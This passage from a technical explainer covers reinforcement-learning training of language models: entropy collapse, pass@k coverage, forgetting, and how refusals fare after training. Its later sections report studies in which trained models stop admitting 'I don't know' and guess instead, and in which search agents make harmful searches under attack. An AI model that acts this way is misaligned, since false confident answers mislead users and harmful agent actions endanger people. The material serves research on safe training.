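where η is the step size. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and makes a mistake, C, in the remaining 30%. Both methods earn 1 point, so the average reward is 0.7 and both have an advantage of 0.3, without dividing by the standard deviation. With η = 1, A's score rises by 0.18 and B's by only 0.03, because the model uses B less often. C's score falls by 0.21. The new probabilities are 67.5% for A, 9.7% for B and 22.8% for C. B has become less likely although it is always correct, and the entropy has fallen from 0.90 to 0.83. The pendulum controller similarly came to favour one of two equally good swings.

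### One attempt against many

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows what share of the problems the model can solve at all when sampled many times. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

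The two measures can move in opposite directions. The table shows an invented test in which half the problems are easy and half are hard.

| | Success per attempt, easy half | Success per attempt, hard half | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 80% | 0.2% | 40% | 59% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in maths, coding and image-based problems. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

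| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell even on the training problems, so the loss wasn't confined to unfamiliar prompts. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 on the test rose 3.2 points while pass@256 fell 4.4 points. The loss also depended on the algorithm. In a comparison using the GRPO scores shown for step 150, three of the other five algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256.

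On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, another trained model solved 19 and its starting model solved 23, including those 19. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, at least one answer was backed by valid reasoning. The pattern in coding is harder to attribute to guessing because a program has to pass a set of tests.

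Low entropy explains only part of the loss. When the researchers made the trained model's sampling random enough to match the original's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Training seems to have changed which solutions the model is most likely to produce, as well as how much more likely they are than others.

### Can training add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. Agents that learn Go or Atari games find new strategies, but a language model has far more possible outputs. Most answers that depart far from what it learned in pretraining are nonsense and receive no reward, so training rarely reinforces a new method. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k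 they tested.

Later work challenges this as a general limit. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages brought a model to a 100% success rate on artificial problems designed to require new strategies. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), supporters of prolonged training argue that it lets a model solve some problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training raised pass@256 in some tests and lowered it in others, with an average slightly below the starting model's. The paper argues that a curriculum designed around the limits of a model's ability can extend those limits.

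Both effects can occur in one run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the model became able to solve more problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within its new limits. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the conflict to problem difficulty. Sharpening helps on easy problems, but on problems at the edge of the model's ability, it can make the model settle on a wrong approach before sampling enough correct ones.

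The measured limit also depends on the tools a model may use. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k with a second variable, the number of interactions with the environment. On one type of question, a model with no reinforcement learning had a pass@64 of 6% without interaction and 84% with one round.

As of 2026, researchers mainly disagree about the conditions under which training extends a model's ability. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that ordinary training can narrow coverage, but they don't establish a limit on what longer training, larger models or better-chosen problems could achieve.

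### Keeping more options open

The standard way to keep entropy up is to reward it directly. Cui and colleagues found the weight on this reward hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not improve accuracy over the other settings.

They then looked for the tokens responsible for the collapse. For each token, they multiplied how far its log-probability was above average by how far its advantage was above average. The product is large when the model is already confident in a token and the update would make it more confident. It averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random 0.02% of all tokens, chosen from the high-scoring ones, out of each update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in training but penalises changes to their probabilities.

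| Method | Average accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Average accuracy, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit on updates | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These figures are averages over seven maths benchmarks. They measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the methods preserved coverage over many attempts. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better pass@k from adjusting the limits on how far one update can change a token's probability. The upper limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so it leaves rare tokens little room to rise. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while one at 50% can rise to 60%.

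More entropy isn't always better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that Clip-Cov slowed some entropy collapses but didn't prevent them. One run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy but had erratic accuracy, while other runs made useful improvements with low entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions whether entropy directly determines performance. Low entropy may still do harm that accuracy doesn't measure, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely had less reliable confidence in their answers.

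### Why other abilities mostly survive

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether models lose abilities that further training doesn't exercise, in which case a model trained only on maths should get worse at most other things. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model separately on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. They made dozens of versions by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and coding.

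Reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did, and the gap was widest after training on maths. Neither kind of training included the old tasks, so their absence alone can't explain the forgetting.

How far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's predicted forgetting much better. The example with methods A and B shows why the two kinds of training differ. The distance is Σ q log(q/p), where p is the original probabilities and q the new ones. The closest policy that always solves the problem drops C and keeps A and B in their old ratio, so their probabilities become 86% and 14% and the distance is 0.36. A policy that always uses A has a distance of 0.51. A model trained on supervised examples that all use B ends up at 2.30, although it is just as accurate.

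Reinforcement learning can therefore remove nearly all the variety from a model's answers while leaving the model fairly close to where it started, because the method it settles on is usually one it already tended to use. This is how sampling can narrow while abilities remain well preserved.

In a small image-recognition experiment, the distance on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. For the language models, the distance on the new task accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the supervised labels that would move the image network least, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm.

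Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and penalises wrong ones, and another test separated the effects of these two features. An algorithm that only reinforced the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while one that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in the Llama and Qwen families, and attributed the advantage to training on the model's own data. Samples from a slightly older version of the model may be enough, in which case getting the benefit would take less computation.

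These results are evidence against the idea that unused abilities steadily erode. They are weaker evidence about rare situations, because the old benchmarks measure broad abilities and report averages. A model could keep its general knowledge score but lose the ability to respond well to one unusual kind of request. For example, Shen and colleagues' models did worse on some individual problems even within the task they were training on. Shenfeld and colleagues also leave open whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

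### Admitting that a problem has no answer

Some behaviour declines because the reward discourages it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 maths problems, then gave them problems with missing or contradictory information. They instructed the models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

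Every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned a reward of 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earned 0.05 on average. The model faced this choice throughout training, and the reward always favoured answering. The resulting tendency to guess differs from forgetting through lack of practice, and replaying more of the same problems would make it worse.

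Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. If a model couldn't tell which problems were unanswerable, declining would earn 0.1 on average and answering would earn 0.9p, where p is its chance of solving an answerable problem. It should therefore decline whenever p is below about 11%. A model that learns to recognise missing information can earn more.

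| Model | Declined unanswerable problems, ordinary training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | Competition accuracy, ordinary training | Competition accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

The competition had only 40 problems, and accuracy on four other maths benchmarks fell by at most 5 points. A mixture with 1% unanswerable problems had little effect, but the smallest model needed 30%. When half the problems in the mixture were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

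The habit of declining also carried over to factual questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable ones. But the researchers measured accuracy only on maths, so the models may also have begun to decline factual questions they could have answered. An agent that finds a file missing in the middle of a long task faces a similar choice between stopping and inventing a way forward, but these tests don't measure which it would do.

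### Refusing harmful requests

Refusals of harmful requests held up better. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after training on maths or code, using 1,418 harmful prompts and two automatic judges. Reinforcement learning lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples raised it by 24.8 points.

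The average conceals changes in both directions. The table gives the rates for the largest set, 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on maths, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on maths, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
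| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a model that started with little safety behaviour. The models that began with low rates of harmful answers stayed the same or got somewhat worse. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose by 5.8 points, about four times the standard error, so the rise is probably not due to chance, although the rate hardly changed on the four smaller sets. The results still compare well with supervised fine-tuning, but they don't show that reinforcement learning preserves every refusal.

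Training a model to use tools can preserve its initial refusals but make its later actions less safe. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) tested models trained to answer questions with a search engine. When they received harmful requests, they mostly still refused and made harmless searches. Under attack, however, they made a series of harmful searches, and their searches were less safe than those of the models they were trained from. This gap appeared at all five positions in the search sequence. A test that sends a harmful prompt and checks only for a refusal would miss this, so evaluators have to start the model partway through a task that is already going wrong, as with game agents.

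Developers can give a model continued practice at refusing by adding harmful prompts to its training, but rewarding safety alone would favour refusing everything. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) therefore mixes harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts. The model earns a reward for answering harmful prompts safely and the others helpfully. The ambiguous prompts, which resemble harmful requests, reduce unnecessary refusals.

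### What a reference-model penalty covers

Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. It works like the KL penalty that kept robots close to their offline policy. Developers average the penalty over the training prompts and the model's own answers. If those prompts are all maths problems, the penalty doesn't directly limit how the model answers a harmful request. Imitation on current states had the same gap in the NetHack experiments.

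Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for refusals to survive training. If higher-reward ways of answering a prompt are no more or less safe than the others, favouring them leaves average safety unchanged. Without that assumption, they prove only that the safety rate changes by at most √χ², where χ² measures how far training has shifted the probabilities of the different ways of answering. If training raises success on a prompt from 50% to 100% by dropping the failures, χ² is 1 and the bound allows the safety rate to change by any amount, so the measurements are better evidence than the bound.

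The penalty's measured effects on reasoning are discouraging. In Cui and colleagues' tests, it kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. Yue and colleagues found that a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though staying near the original model might be expected to preserve its coverage. Tang and colleagues used a penalty in the first stage of training and removed it in the second because they thought it would restrict exploration unnecessarily. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting without any penalty, and Chen and colleagues also attribute the retention they measured to the model's own data.

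Developers could protect refusals directly by also calculating the penalty on harmful prompts. This would preserve whatever the reference model does, so the reference must already behave well on those prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong penalty would have kept the rate of harmful answers near 62.6% instead of letting it fall to 38.0%.
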